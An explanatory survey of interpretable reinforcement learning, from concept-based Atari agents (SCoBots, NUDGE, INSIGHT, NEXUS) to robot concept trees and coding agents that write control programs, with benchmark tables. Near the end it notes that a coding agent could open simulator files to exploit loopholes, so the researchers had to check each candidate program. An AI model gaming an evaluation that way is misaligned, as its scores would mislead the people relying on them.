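An expert can guide a SCoBots agent by removing objects, relations or actions that seem irrelevant, or by adding rewards based on the concepts. The table compares guided agents, unguided agents and a neural network that learned from images, all after 20 million frames.

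| Game | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | Neural network | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Boxing | 97 | 69 | 90 | 4 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |

The SCoBots agents match or beat the network on most of these games, but the network is a weak baseline. These versions of the games repeat the previous action at random a quarter of the time. On an older version without these repeats, the same kind of network scored 13,297 on Kangaroo. The researchers give no SCoBots score for that version, so the table cannot show how much return the readable policies lose compared with a strong neural agent.

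### The Pong agents that watched their opponent

The unguided SCoBots agent for Pong scored 17.2 out of a possible 21 points while largely ignoring the ball. The researchers discovered this when they followed one of its decisions through the tree and saw that it tested the vertical distance between the two paddles.

This works because the game's code makes the opponent follow the ball with a slight delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the opponent and the ball was 0.996. In the frame above, the two distances are 26 and 28, so a rule based on either one moves the paddle the same way. The opponent's position may even be more reliable than the ball's, because the ball flickers on screen.

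To test this reading of the tree, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, a change that a person watching the ball would hardly notice. The SCoBots agent fell to the level of random play, as did neural agents trained on the normal game. Saliency maps of the neural agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked like a sensible basis for their decisions.

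The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent. It could play both versions of the game and scored 17.5 on the normal one, so the correction did not lower the return. In a separate experiment, they added a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. That agent did not rely on the opponent either, and the reward made winning shots 2.7 times as frequent at the start of training.

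The researchers suspected the flaw after reading the tree and confirmed it by modifying the game. The same modification would have exposed the flaw in the neural agents without any tree, but the researchers describe it as previously unknown, even though Pong is one of the most familiar games in the field. The correction also had unusually little downside. Removing an object also prevents the agent from using it legitimately, such as to aim away from the opponent, and in another game that could lower the return.

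The researchers found the flaw by following one path, which is much easier than reading the whole policy. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete SCoBots tree for Pong with about 30 tests, four of which lead to the same action whatever the answer. Another test subtracts the opponent's vertical position from the ball's horizontal position. Both inputs are named, but their difference has no obvious meaning in the game.

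### Learning the objects together with the policy

NUDGE and SCoBots both treat the list of objects as given. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, built a system called INSIGHT that starts from images:

```
1. a neural agent plays the game and records 10,000 frames
2. two existing vision models outline the objects and track them
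3. a smaller, faster network learns to predict each object's presence,
   size and position from the image
4. equations turn the positions in the last four frames into a score
   for each action
```

The equations come from a network whose units compute squares, cubes, products and sums. A penalty pushes most of its weights towards zero, which leaves a formula. A separate neural policy explores the game while the equations learn to imitate it. The network that locates the objects keeps learning during this phase, so the reward can improve its accuracy on the objects that matter.

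INSIGHT had a higher average score than a neural agent of the same design on seven of nine Atari games. On the other two, BeamRider and Qbert, its average was 1% and 5% lower. Each average covers only three training runs, and several of the differences are smaller than the spread between runs. In a driving simulator, INSIGHT succeeded in 63% of episodes, compared with 49% for the neural agent.

These results also show how much the training method matters. When Luo and colleagues ran Landajuela and colleagues' equation search on the object positions from step 3, it scored 4.3 on Breakout, compared with 410 for INSIGHT. Both methods produce equations over object positions, so most of the difference probably comes from training. Some may come from the positions themselves, because INSIGHT kept improving them and the older method could not.

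But when reward is used to improve the positions, a variable may stop meaning what its name suggests. For the objects that the equations used, the average position error was 1.3% of the screen on Pong and 14.8% on Freeway. On Breakout it was 5.4%, compared with 2.5% in a version that kept the locating network fixed. Training may have made some coordinates carry other information that helps the score. The equation's arithmetic would still be correct, but someone who took its variable names literally would misunderstand it.

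The equations are also long. The longest formula in the INSIGHT policy for Pong that Emunds and colleagues print has about 25 terms, including products of the two paddles' heights in different frames. Luo and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to explain such formulas in words. Its explanation of one decision showed that the action was more sensitive to the opponent's paddle than to the ball, which is the same shortcut that the SCoBots tree had revealed. The explanation also described the movement of the agent's own paddle incorrectly.

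### Readable choices among neural skills

An agent that chooses every joystick movement by rules can end up with long rules and still play badly. BlendRL, by Shindo and colleagues, combines such rules with a neural policy and a mechanism that switches between them. The neural policy can act where the rules lack a needed concept, but its reasons for a move can't be read.

Emunds and colleagues place the boundary elsewhere. In their system, NEXUS, neural networks learn skills such as rescuing divers, and readable rules decide at every step which skill is in control. These are the rules for Seaquest, in plain words:

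```
if oxygen is low or all divers are on board:   surface
otherwise, if an enemy is close:               fight enemies
otherwise, if a diver is available:            rescue divers
otherwise:                                     fight enemies
```

Each skill has its own reward function and learns from all recorded play, including steps when another skill was in control. In a second version, several conditions can hold at once and a neural network picks among the permitted skills, so the choice is only partly readable. In a third version, a network alone chooses the skill.

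The next table shows how the systems performed when given object lists directly. In Seaquest without enemies, the agent only has to rescue divers and manage its oxygen, which a person would find easier.

| Agent | Seaquest: return | Seaquest: divers rescued | Seaquest without enemies: return | Kangaroo: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (PPO) | 915 | 6.7 | 0 | 550 |
| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 113 | 1,522 |
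| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 24,756 | 1,956 |
| NEXUS, neural choice of skill | 2,101 | 9.2 | 0 | 1,889 |
| NEXUS, readable rules | 2,229 | 12.4 | 9,417 | 1,030 |

On the normal version of Seaquest, NEXUS did about equally well whether readable rules or a neural network chose its skills. On Kangaroo, the version with rules had a 45% lower return than the neural version. Return is a questionable measure there, because an agent can earn more by punching monkeys than by climbing to rescue the young kangaroo. The version with rules got further up the level despite its lower return.

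The rules had a clear advantage when the enemies disappeared. Both agents with a neural top level scored nothing, while the rules no longer selected fighting when a diver was available. BlendRL had the highest average score, but the standard deviation across runs exceeded that average. All the scores on the normal version are far below the human score of about 20,000, so matching these neural agents is a modest achievement.

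Emunds and colleagues report that the Seaquest rules need three checks per decision on average, compared with 23.6 for NUDGE's 16 rules. The comparison excludes the networks that carry out the skills. NUDGE's longer list explains each movement of the submarine, while the four lines above explain only its current purpose.

NEXUS requires discrete actions. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptTree*, apply a similar division to a physical robot arm with real-valued motor commands:

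```
camera image
  → fixed vision network                   512 numbers
  → concept layer                          11 to 21 values between 0 and 1,

such as "bread inside microwave"
  → decision tree, at most seven tests     one skill, such as "close microwave"
  → neural controller for that skill       continuous movements of the arm
```

The tree never has to output a real number, so the approach avoids the rapid growth in the number of leaves that occurs in continuous control. However, it leaves the movement itself unexplained, so if the arm drops a cup while carrying out the correct skill, the tree cannot show why.

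Wen and colleagues measured how much of the correct skill sequence each method completed before its first wrong choice. All the methods in this table also received information from the previous step.

| Task | ConceptTree | Linear model on the same concepts | Vision-language model choosing directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting away fruit and snacks | 95% | 100% | 43% |
| Heating bread | 85% | 80% | 68% |
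| Pouring cola and storing milk | 95% | 87% | 20% |
| Brewing coffee | 37% | 18% | 5% |

The vision-language model, a large network that takes both images and text, chose actions based on a description of the task, while the concept layer and the tree learned from demonstrations of that same task. A fairer test of how much performance is lost by using a readable policy would compare the tree with a neural network trained on the same demonstrations, but the main results don't include that baseline. The table shows that the readable policy works well on three of the four tasks, but not how large that loss is.

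In the bread task, the tree made it possible to trace and correct a mistake. The robot chose to open the microwave door instead of closing it, although the bread was already inside. The tree had tested whether the value of "bread inside microwave" exceeded 0.578, and the concept layer had output 0.555. Setting that value to 1 changed the choice to the correct skill. Wen and colleagues locate such errors by comparing the path taken through the tree with the nearest path to the correct skill, so someone must already know which skill is correct. The edit corrects only one decision, and the concept layer may make the same mistake on the next image.

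ConceptTree's concepts can also stop matching their names. The concept layer is trained both to match yes-or-no labels and to help predict the correct skill. On the coffee task, the best completion rate rose from 44% without the skill-prediction goal to 80% when that goal had the most weight. Wen and colleagues warn that too much weight on skill prediction can distort the concepts, and on the cola task it also lowered the completion rate.

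### Which part can a person read?

Each system combines readable and unreadable parts, and people have to supply different things for each.

| System | Readable part | Unreadable part | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | weighted rules that choose each action | object detection, unless the game provides the objects | possible conditions and how to compute them |
| SCoBots | relations and the tree that chooses each action | object detection, unless the game provides the objects | relation functions, choice of objects, extra rewards |
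| INSIGHT | equations that score each action | the network that locates objects | an interpretation of which variable is which object |
| BlendRL | the rules, while they are in control | the neural policy | possible conditions and how to compute them |
| NEXUS | rules that choose a skill, and each skill's reward | how each skill chooses its actions | skills, rules and rewards |
| ConceptTree | concept values and the tree that chooses a skill | the vision network and motor control | concepts, skills and demonstrations |

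### The cost of naming concepts

The number of possible concepts grows quickly with the number of objects. Pong has three moving objects, which form three pairs. If every brick in Breakout counts as an object, its 108 bricks, paddle and ball form 5,995 pairs, and each pair can have several relations. A tree can omit most of these relations, but the computer still has to calculate them at every step, and the search includes more irrelevant tests.

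Unguided SCoBots agents took under eight hours to train on Pong and more than 25 on Seaquest, which has many more objects. When experts guided the agents by removing objects and relations, training took about six hours on Pong and nine on Seaquest. The neural network took about 11 hours on each game. Expert guidance saves computing time but requires someone who knows the game, and a poor choice can lower the return. On Boxing, the guided agent scored 28 points less than the unguided one, perhaps because the experts had removed the fighters' previous positions, which show how they are moving.

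Extra rewards can also lead to unintended behavior. For Skiing, Delfosse and colleagues first rewarded the agent for its position relative to the two flags of the next gate. The agent learned to stop between the flags, and the researchers had to add a reward for speed before it would ski down the slope.

A missing concept can make a good policy impossible to express. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that NUDGE can approximate a neural policy only if its language has the necessary conditions. In their own Atari tests, where an expert supplied the rules, NUDGE beat a deep Q-network on Asterix and came close to it on Freeway. When Luo and colleagues adapted the Asterix template to other games, NUDGE scored −7.2 on Pong and 3.4 on Breakout. An expert in those games might have written better conditions, so these scores depend partly on the human input.

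Some information is hard to express as an object. In MsPacman, the agent has to know the layout of the maze as well as the positions of the ghosts. ConceptTree's concepts describe a single image, so they cannot record what the robot has already done. Adding the concepts from the previous step raised ConceptTree's completion rate on the bread task from 36% to 85%.

Errors in finding objects have had mixed effects. SCoBots agents with neural action selectors still learned comparable policies on every game except Kangaroo when 5% of the objects were hidden at random and the rest were shifted by a few pixels. The SCoBots paper does not report this test for the trees, whose sharp thresholds might react differently. Emunds and colleagues hid 10% of the objects. On Seaquest, all methods lost a lot of return when the errors appeared only after training, but NEXUS lost little if it had also trained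 with them. On Kangaroo, errors that appeared only after training unexpectedly improved every method's results.

Random errors of this kind are easier to handle than those of a real detector, which may miss the same object every time. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) built a version of SCoBots for Atari with an object detector that learned without human labels, described in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*. According to the SCoBots researchers, replacing OCAtari with such a detector after training lowers performance, and training the policy with the detector from the start gives better results.

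Language and vision models now do part of the design work. For ConceptTree, a language model proposed concepts from a description of the task and its skills, and people removed those that were ambiguous, redundant or not visible. A vision-language model then answered yes or no for each concept on one image out of every 50, and the other 49 received the same answers. When Wen and colleagues replaced these answers with a measure of image-text similarity that takes less computation, performance fell substantially and the trees became larger. The designers still had to provide the skills, a trained controller for each, and demonstrations of the correct order.

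For NEXUS, GPT-4o drafted skills, rewards and rules for the Atari games from their manuals. Emunds and colleagues kept most of the structure but corrected thresholds, priorities and reward terms by hand. The Kangaroo draft used a list of apple positions that did not exist in the game's data, which a programmer would notice as soon as the code ran. The Seaquest draft calculated the number of rescued divers as six minus the number of divers with a valid position. If the game's data lists only divers still in the water, the code would count six rescues whenever the water was empty and send the submarine to the surface. It would run without an error message, so someone who understands the game has to read the code to find the mistake.

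## Programs as policies, from hand-made languages to coding agents

The rules that GPT-4o drafted for NEXUS were short programs, and people corrected them by hand. Researchers had been using algorithms to learn control programs for years before language models could write them. Much of the human work in that earlier research went into designing a small language for the programs.

### Searching a hand-made language

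In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) learned programs that drive a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. The policy receives 29 sensor readings and outputs two real numbers, for acceleration and steering.

Their language contains constants, arithmetic, a function that looks up an earlier sensor reading and a function that combines a series of past readings, for example by adding them. This still allows far too many programs to search, so the designer also writes a sketch, a template that every candidate must fit. The driving sketch allows only if-statements that switch between PID controllers. A PID controller is a standard feedback formula in industry that adds up terms for the current error, the sum of recent errors, and the rate at which the measured quantity is changing.

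The search, called Neurally Directed Program Search, needs a trained network as a guide:

```
1. train a neural network to drive, and record a lap
2. find several programs that imitate it, start with the one that
   earns the highest return
3. drive with the current program, and add states from that drive to
   the data, labelled with the network's actions
4. list programs of similar structure, shorter ones first, and tune
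   their constants to match the network's actions
5. keep the closest match, and return to step 3 until the return
   stops improving
```

Step 3 comes from DAgger, and *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) describes the whole method as imitation learning through DAgger. The resulting program for acceleration uses only two of the 29 sensors. In simplified notation, it reads:

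```
target        =  0.44 if |track position| < 0.001, otherwise 0.40
error         =  target − engine speed
acceleration  =  3.97·error + 0.01·(sum of the last five errors)
                 − 48.79·(change in engine speed since the last step)
```

Suppose the engine speed is 0.40 and has risen by 0.002 in each recent step. If the car is on the centre line, the formula gives about 0.06. Anywhere else it gives about −0.10, because the engine has already reached its target speed and is still speeding up. A reader can therefore see that the formula sets a higher target engine speed in the middle of the track.

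The programs could complete laps but performed worse than the neural policies. However, they drove more smoothly, tolerated more noise and transferred more easily to tracks outside the training set. When Verma and colleagues searched for programs by return alone, without the network, the results were poor because return changes irregularly from one program to the next.

### Alternating between a network and a program

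A fixed teacher may behave in ways that no short program can copy, as it did for small decision trees. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let the teacher and the program develop together. Their method, PROPEL, repeats two steps:

```
start with a program π, then repeat:

1. improve:   keep π fixed and train a network f by policy gradient,
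              so that the action is  π(s) + λ·f(s)
2. project:   fit a new program to imitate this combined policy,
              using DAgger, and discard f
```

Gradient methods work in the first step because only the network changes. The constant λ limits the size of the network's correction. If the program brakes too late, for example, the network can learn to brake slightly earlier, and the next program only has to reproduce that change.

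PROPEL clearly outperformed earlier program-learning methods on three continuous control tasks, including TORCS. Its language was a simplified version of the 2018 language, so the older search could in principle have found similar programs. This suggests that the earlier programs fell short partly because of how they were trained.

Verma and colleagues also proved a bound on this gap. After T rounds, the average cost of the programs exceeds that of the best program by at most a constant times

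```
σ·√(1/T + ε) + β
```

where σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, β their bias and ε the error in imitation. More rounds make 1/T vanish, but the other errors remain. The proof also assumes that the cost is convex, meaning that an average of two policies never costs more than the average of their costs. Driving breaks this assumption. Passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right are both good policies, but their average steers straight into it.

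### A language for factory schedules

*Scheduling That Speaks* applies a hand-made language to an industrial problem and needs no neural guide. In job shop scheduling, each job is a list of operations that must run in order on particular machines, and the aim is to finish the last operation as early as possible. The program does not pick operations directly. At each step it picks one of five simple rules that factories already use, based on five quantities:

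```
if       1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0:
             job with the most work remaining goes first
else if  −1.11 − 0.24·LD + 1.66·AM + 1.35·AO − 1.98·JD + 1.46·ST > 0:
             job with the fewest operations remaining goes first
otherwise:   shortest operation goes first
```

AM is the share of machines that are available, and AO is the share of operations that are available. LD describes how evenly the load is spread over machines, JD describes how evenly the remaining time is spread over jobs, and ST describes the shortest remaining operations. The search repeatedly changes a random part of the program, tunes the weights of each variant with a statistical optimiser, and keeps the best variant.

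The next table shows how much longer each method's schedules were than the best known ones, for three problem sizes in a standard benchmark. PPO trained a neural network to choose among the same five rules. CP-SAT is a general-purpose solver.

| Jobs × machines | Best single rule | PPO | Program, 100 episodes | Program, 10,000 episodes | CP-SAT, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.7% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 9.1% | 0.02% |
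| 50 × 20 | 16.6% | 16.7% | 11.9% | 7.1% | 2.8% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 4.2% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

The program beat the network at every size, even though both chose from the same rules. It took about 22 minutes to train, compared with 77 for the network. At 15 × 15, one neural method that generates whole schedules did better, with a gap of 6.5%, so the restriction to five rules may hurt performance on small problems. The researchers also trained a separate program for each problem, so a factory that worked this way would have a new program to read whenever its orders changed.

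The design effort was modest because the quantities came from earlier research and the rules from long practice in factories, but nobody has a comparable list of rules for making the simulated HalfCheetah robot run.

### Language models write the variations

Language models can write policies in ordinary Python, so the designer no longer needs a special language. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) evolved programs for the discrete-action version of LunarLander. They kept a population of ten programs, scored each over ten episodes, and had GPT-4o write new variants of the better ones.

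The content of the prompt mattered more than the evolutionary scheme. With about 45 calls to the model, a method that showed it a series of programs ordered from worse to better reached an average return of 9. A method that also supplied episode statistics, descriptions of failures and hints about the task reached 67. With about 200 calls, the second method produced a 59-line program that scored 144, compared with 214 for a network trained with PPO on a similar number of simulated steps.

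Guo and colleagues stress that the program landed successfully in 70% of episodes and the network in 60%. If they measured these rates over ten episodes, as they did during the search, the difference is one landing. The program also came from a single extended search, while the results for the shorter searches were averaged over five runs.

### A coding agent that maintains the controller

A coding agent is a language model that can run programs, read the results and edit files over many rounds. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) used the coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, to write controllers without training any neural networks. Weng maintains EnvPool, a library of reinforcement learning environments, and originally wanted policies that needed little compute for testing it.

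Asking for a strategy for the Atari game Breakout gave a mediocre program. The results improved when Weng asked the agent to maintain a whole cycle of work:

```
test what the actions and observations do
  → write code that reads the state
  → write the policy and run full episodes
  → save scores, logs and videos
  → look for the cause of failures
  → edit the policy, simplify it, and check that old abilities still work
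```

In Breakout, an early program stopped scoring at 387 points. It returned every ball, but the ball had settled into a loop that hit no more bricks. Codex found the loop by looking at a video and the last steps of the log. It added a rule that shifts the paddle's aim after a long period without reward, which raised the score to 507. A correction for fast, low balls raised it to 839, and further adjustments for the end of the game brought it to the maximum of 864.

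A score of 387 alone would not have revealed the loop. Gradient methods normally learn only from rewards, while a coding agent can also use a video, an error message or a note about an earlier failure.

### How much of the Ant score comes from the rules?

Ant is a simulated four-legged robot with eight torques. Codex gave it a rhythmic gait, in which the legs on the left and right swing in opposite phase:

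```
hip target     =  rhythmic swing + correction for heading
hip torque     =  k·(hip target − hip angle)

ankle target   =  rhythmic swing + correction for balance
ankle torque   =  k·(ankle target − ankle angle)
```

The first version averaged 2,292 over five episodes. Better steering, new constants and a more detailed swing pattern raised this to 3,162 after 50,000 environment steps. Up to this point the controller is readable, because every torque pulls a joint towards a target and each part of the target has a purpose.

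The agent then stopped improving the gait alone and added planning with a physics model:

```
at every step:

1. compute the gait's torques
2. generate dozens of small random corrections for the next few steps
3. simulate each of them in a local copy of the robot and score it
4. apply the gait's torques plus the first correction of the best plan
```

The first planned episode scored 3,636. After more tuning, the controller averaged 6,006 over five episodes, which is 2,844 more than the best rules-only score. That difference is an upper estimate of the gain from planning, because the agent also made the gait faster and adapted it to the robot's speed. Weng does not report the final gait's score without the planner.

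On HalfCheetah, the controller averaged 11,837 over five episodes, slightly above the SAC networks in Mania and colleagues' comparison. It too combines a readable gait with planning. The result shows that a program can match a good network on this task when it can simulate the robot, but there is no score for the gait alone, so the return from the readable rules is unknown.

With the planner, a reader can understand how the program chooses an action but could not calculate which one it will choose. One of the earlier versions compared 48 plans of eight steps each for every action, which takes 384 simulated steps of physics. Weng's count of environment steps excludes these simulated steps, so a thousand-step episode with this planner adds 1,000 to the count but uses 384,000 simulated steps.

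On a physical robot, the model would be imperfect, and planning can exploit a model's errors, as it did in Hein and colleagues' cart-pole study.

### Named features with fitted weights

Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, avoided planning altogether. For MuJoCo tasks, their policy has the form

```
action = clip( W·φ(o, t) )
```

where o is the observation, t is the number of steps since the start of the episode, and clip keeps each torque within its limits. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes φ, a function that returns 14 numbers. Augmented Random Search, the method that Mania and colleagues used for linear policies, then finds the weights W. The researchers repeat this for six independently written versions of φ and keep the best.

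For HalfCheetah, the model wrote these terms:

```
 1  constant 1                         8  rate of tilt
 2  body height                        9  sum of back-leg joint speeds
 3  body tilt                         10  sum of front-leg joint speeds
 4  sum of back-leg joint angles      11  tilt × forward speed
 5  sum of front-leg joint angles     12  sin(0.3·t)
 6  forward speed                     13  cos(0.15·t)
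 7  vertical speed                    14  difference between front and back legs
```

A smooth limit keeps terms 2 to 11 and term 14 between −1 and 1. Terms 12 and 13 act as clocks that repeat about every one and two seconds. After fitting, the clocks had small weights, so the gait depends mostly on the robot's current state.

This controller scored 3,959. HalfCheetah has no bonus for staying upright, and the robot ran 213 metres in 50 seconds, so the score reflects real running. But Mania and colleagues' plain linear maps averaged 5,024 with the same kind of search. Ahmed and colleagues did not include a linear map as a baseline, and the search budgets may differ. The score may be lower because φ discards information. The six joint angles enter only through terms 4, 5 and 14, so leg poses with the same values for these three terms lead to the same torques.

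The features reduce the policy from 102 weights to 84 and give its inputs names, but they do not make it sparse. According to the prompt given to the language model, the search will drive the weights of useless terms to zero, but random search has no mechanism for this. A reader still has to consider up to 14 terms for every torque.

On Humanoid, the controller scored 473 and finished 0.44 metres behind its starting point. It collected 512 points for staying upright, more than its total score. At five points per step, that is about 100 steps, so the robot apparently fell in the first tenth of the episode. Linear policies have scored above 11,000 on Humanoid, so a linear rule over the full state can make the robot walk. It is unclear whether 14 terms are too few to express a walk or the search missed a solution.

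Even a fairly high return needs checking against how far the controller moves. The Hopper and Walker2d controllers scored 1,155 and 1,389 but moved only 1.5 and 3.1 metres in 1,000 steps.

### Flow control with equal simulation budgets

Neither of these studies gave programs and networks the same amount of simulated experience on continuous control. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) gave both the same amount on 13 tasks in which a controller must influence a moving fluid, for example by blowing small jets to reduce drag on a cylinder. Most of the tasks have real-valued actions. The coding agents could revise their programs freely, but they had only as many simulation steps as the neural methods, and steps from abandoned trials counted toward the limit.

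A valid program could use only the public observations and could not contain a trained network. The agents also could not read the simulator's hidden variables or copy the simulator to look ahead. The last rule would have excluded the planner in Weng's Ant controller.

The best program beat the best of three neural methods on eight tasks, matched it on two and did worse on three. This is the strongest evidence so far that readable programs can match networks in continuous control, because both were given the same tasks, observations and simulation budget. However, the comparison uses only the best program and the best network on each task, so it does not measure how reliably a single search succeeds.

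One of the tasks is to smooth the waves on a thin film of liquid flowing down a surface. Five jets act on the film, and each has sensors a little way upstream. The program for jet j is, with rounded constants:

```
shape    =  mean − 0.58·slope + 0.92·curvature − 0.23·last value
command  =  −0.35·0.95^(j−1)·(shape 11 steps ago) + 0.03
jet      =  0.16·command + 0.84·(previous jet)
```

The first line describes the shape of the wave at the sensors. The second delays the response by 11 steps, roughly the time the wave takes to reach the jet, and then counteracts the wave. The third smooths the jet's changes. The full program also limits commands and ignores very small ones. Garnier and colleagues warn against reading physical meaning into the exact coefficients, but the delay has a clear explanation that an engineer could check.

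A turbulent channel shows how a program can stay short when there are many sensors. The controller receives the velocities along two walls of a grid with about 4,000 cells per wall. It normalises them and, at every point, computes

```
push = −0.26·(velocity away from the wall) + 0.21·(velocity along the wall)
```

The program then averages neighbouring values and subtracts the mean for each wall. This cut drag by nearly 40%, compared with about 30% for the best network. The observation is very high-dimensional, but the same small rule applies everywhere on the wall, so the reader has to understand it only once. Such repetition is harder to exploit on HalfCheetah or Humanoid because a robot's joints have different roles.

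More information did not always help. When the agent received measurements from the whole flow around the cylinder instead of a few sensors, its best score fell from −0.12 to −0.33. The full measurements contain everything the program needs, so the lower score must come from the search for a program.

Some of the programs use little or no feedback. The one for mixing a fluid alternates between two actions every 42 steps, and another follows a fixed schedule of 18 values. These programs are easy to read, but they suggest that parts of the benchmark do not require a policy that responds to its observations. By contrast, the program for the cylinder's jets uses a "learned vector" with a weight for every sensor reading, which is hardly more readable than any other long linear map.

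### Sixteen tasks with 128 episodes each

In *EvoPolicyGym*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how well coding agents perform with very little experience. Each agent could run 128 training episodes per task. The researchers then chose its best program on 16 hidden episodes and scored that program on 32 others, so that overfitting to the training episodes would not raise the score.

On HalfCheetah, the programs from MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.5 scored 606 and 602, Claude Opus 4.7's scored 452, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scored about 0. Random actions scored −292. A return of 600 corresponds to a speed well under 1.5 metres per second, so the two best programs moved the robot forward but did not make it run well.

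On Ant, three of the four agents scored between 983 and 990, probably by standing almost still for 1,000 steps, since Ant normally gives one point per step for staying healthy. The controller from Ahmed and colleagues probably reached its score of 1,004 the same way.

Wang and colleagues left out neural baselines because networks need far more than 128 episodes to train. So the results compare the agents only with one another and do not measure how far their programs fall short of optimal performance.

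### Why the scores differ so much

The programs in these studies scored from about 0 to 11,837 on HalfCheetah. The next table compares the main results with those of linear policies found by random search.

| Policy | HalfCheetah | Ant | Steps in the environment | Simulates physics to choose actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng, rules only | not reported | 3,162 | 50,000 (Ant) | no |
| Weng, rules and planning | 11,837 | 6,006 | about 106,000 (Ant) | yes |
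| Ahmed and colleagues | 3,959 | 1,004 | not reported | no |
| Wang and colleagues, best agent | 606 | 990 | up to 128,000 | no simulator supplied |
| Linear map, random search | 5,024 (average) | 5,146 (best run) | 10 million (HalfCheetah) | no |

Access to a physics model is the most obvious difference, but it does not guarantee a high score. Ahmed and colleagues cite a general planner that scored only 893 on HalfCheetah even with the true simulator. Weng's planner started from a working gait and had to find only small corrections.

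The budget explains part of the gap between random search and the agents with 128 episodes. It cannot explain why those agents stayed near 990 on Ant, since Codex reached 3,162 with fewer steps and an older model. Codex was instructed to keep raising the score, and it recorded its trials in detail. Its run may also have been lucky. Weng describes one successful project, while Wang and colleagues report every run under a fixed protocol.

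Results also depend on the version of the task. Weng also ran Codex unattended on 57 Atari games, without the random action repeats that the SCoBots agents faced. On a scale where 1 is the human score, the median game reached 0.83 with the better type of input, compared with 0.80 and 0.98 for two implementations of PPO. In Montezuma's Revenge, one run earned 400 points by replaying a fixed route of 86 movements. This works only if the game responds identically each time, so random repeats would probably break it.

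### Has the design cost fallen?

A single program is now cheap to produce. Garnier and colleagues paid an average of $11.90 per task for their main coding agent. Ahmed and colleagues needed 120 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, for six Atari games. Nobody had to design a programming language or write a program sketch, and the agents came up with the gait for Ant and the delay for the liquid film.

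But people still had to design the setup in which the agents worked. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) divided their Pong policy into one function that predicts the ball's path and one that moves the paddle, and had a language model write the code for both. By deciding that the policy should predict the ball's path, they had already supplied an important part of the solution. They also wrote different advice for low, medium and high scores. With feedback from short stretches of play alone, the program won by at most 7 points. When they added results from full games and the written advice, it won by 21, the maximum.

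Rules against cheating also add new design work. Unlike a network trained by gradient descent, a coding agent can open the simulator's files. Garnier and colleagues had to specify what counted as a valid program and check each candidate, because an agent might otherwise exploit a loophole in the simulator.

Edits can also make a program worse. In the Atari experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, 72% of episodes scored below the best earlier program in the same run, and 28% scored more than a quarter below the previous episode. Every program ran without crashing, so the damage showed only in the score. The method worked because it always kept a copy of the best version.

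Weng argues that maintenance was the real obstacle to hand-written rules. A new rule fixes one case and breaks another, until nobody dares to delete anything. Coding agents make this maintenance practical if they have tests and recordings that show when the program has lost an old ability. On this view, much of the design effort has moved from writing rules to writing tests, and the agent can do some of that too. The claim is plausible, but it rests on projects that ran for a limited number of trials, and no one has yet tested whether such programs stay in good order over years of changes.

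There is better evidence that programs are easy to adapt. When Garnier and colleagues doubled the number of jets on the liquid film from five to ten, the agent kept the program's structure and changed four constants, including the delay, which went from 11 steps to 8. After about 500 episodes, the new version beat the best network. Ahmed and colleagues changed the physics of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes. Their programs still worked unchanged with stronger gravity and a narrower gap, and in several harder cases new constants were enough. When gravity pointed upwards, no choice of constants could help, because the program's structure relied on flapping to move the bird away from the ground.

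None of these four studies reports how many hours people spent on prompts, rules and checks. The available figures cover fees, calls and simulation steps, the parts of the design effort that have fallen most clearly.

### Is the code still short enough to read?

Programs in hand-made languages stayed small because the designer limited their size. Python has no such limit, so program size now depends on the task and the coding agent.

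| Program | Size |
|---|---|
| Acceleration in TORCS | one condition, two PID formulas |
| Job shop scheduling | two weighted conditions, three rules |
| HalfCheetah, Ahmed and colleagues | 14 terms, 84 weights |
| LunarLander, Guo and colleagues | 59 lines |
| Pong, Kuang and colleagues | 131 lines, 16 independent paths |
| Eleven control tasks, Wang and colleagues | 9 functions, 9 branches on average |
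| CarRacing and four maze tasks, Wang and colleagues | 30 functions, 68 branches, 13 loops on average |

The last two rows are for GPT-5.5, the strongest agent overall in that study. Its programs for control tasks that take a list of numbers as input are short enough for a patient reader to read. Its programs for driving from images and finding keys in mazes are too long for that. They also keep many values in memory between steps, so a person would need to know those values as well as the current observation to work out an action.

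Programs often grow as they improve. The Pong policy of Kuang and colleagues started with 49 lines and two independent paths. The Breakout policy grew from 95 lines to 134, then shrank to 125 while its score kept rising. Guo and colleagues write that longer searches shortened programs from 80 lines to 59, but their table lists 30 to 50 lines for the shorter searches.

Short programs can be harder to follow than they look. The Pong program by Ahmed and colleagues, which scored 18 out of 21, has a comment about where the ball will be in about ten steps, but the code calculates its position only five steps ahead. In their Flappy Bird program, the bird does nothing whether or not three of the conditions hold. A reader who trusted the comments and assumed that every condition had a purpose would misunderstand both programs.

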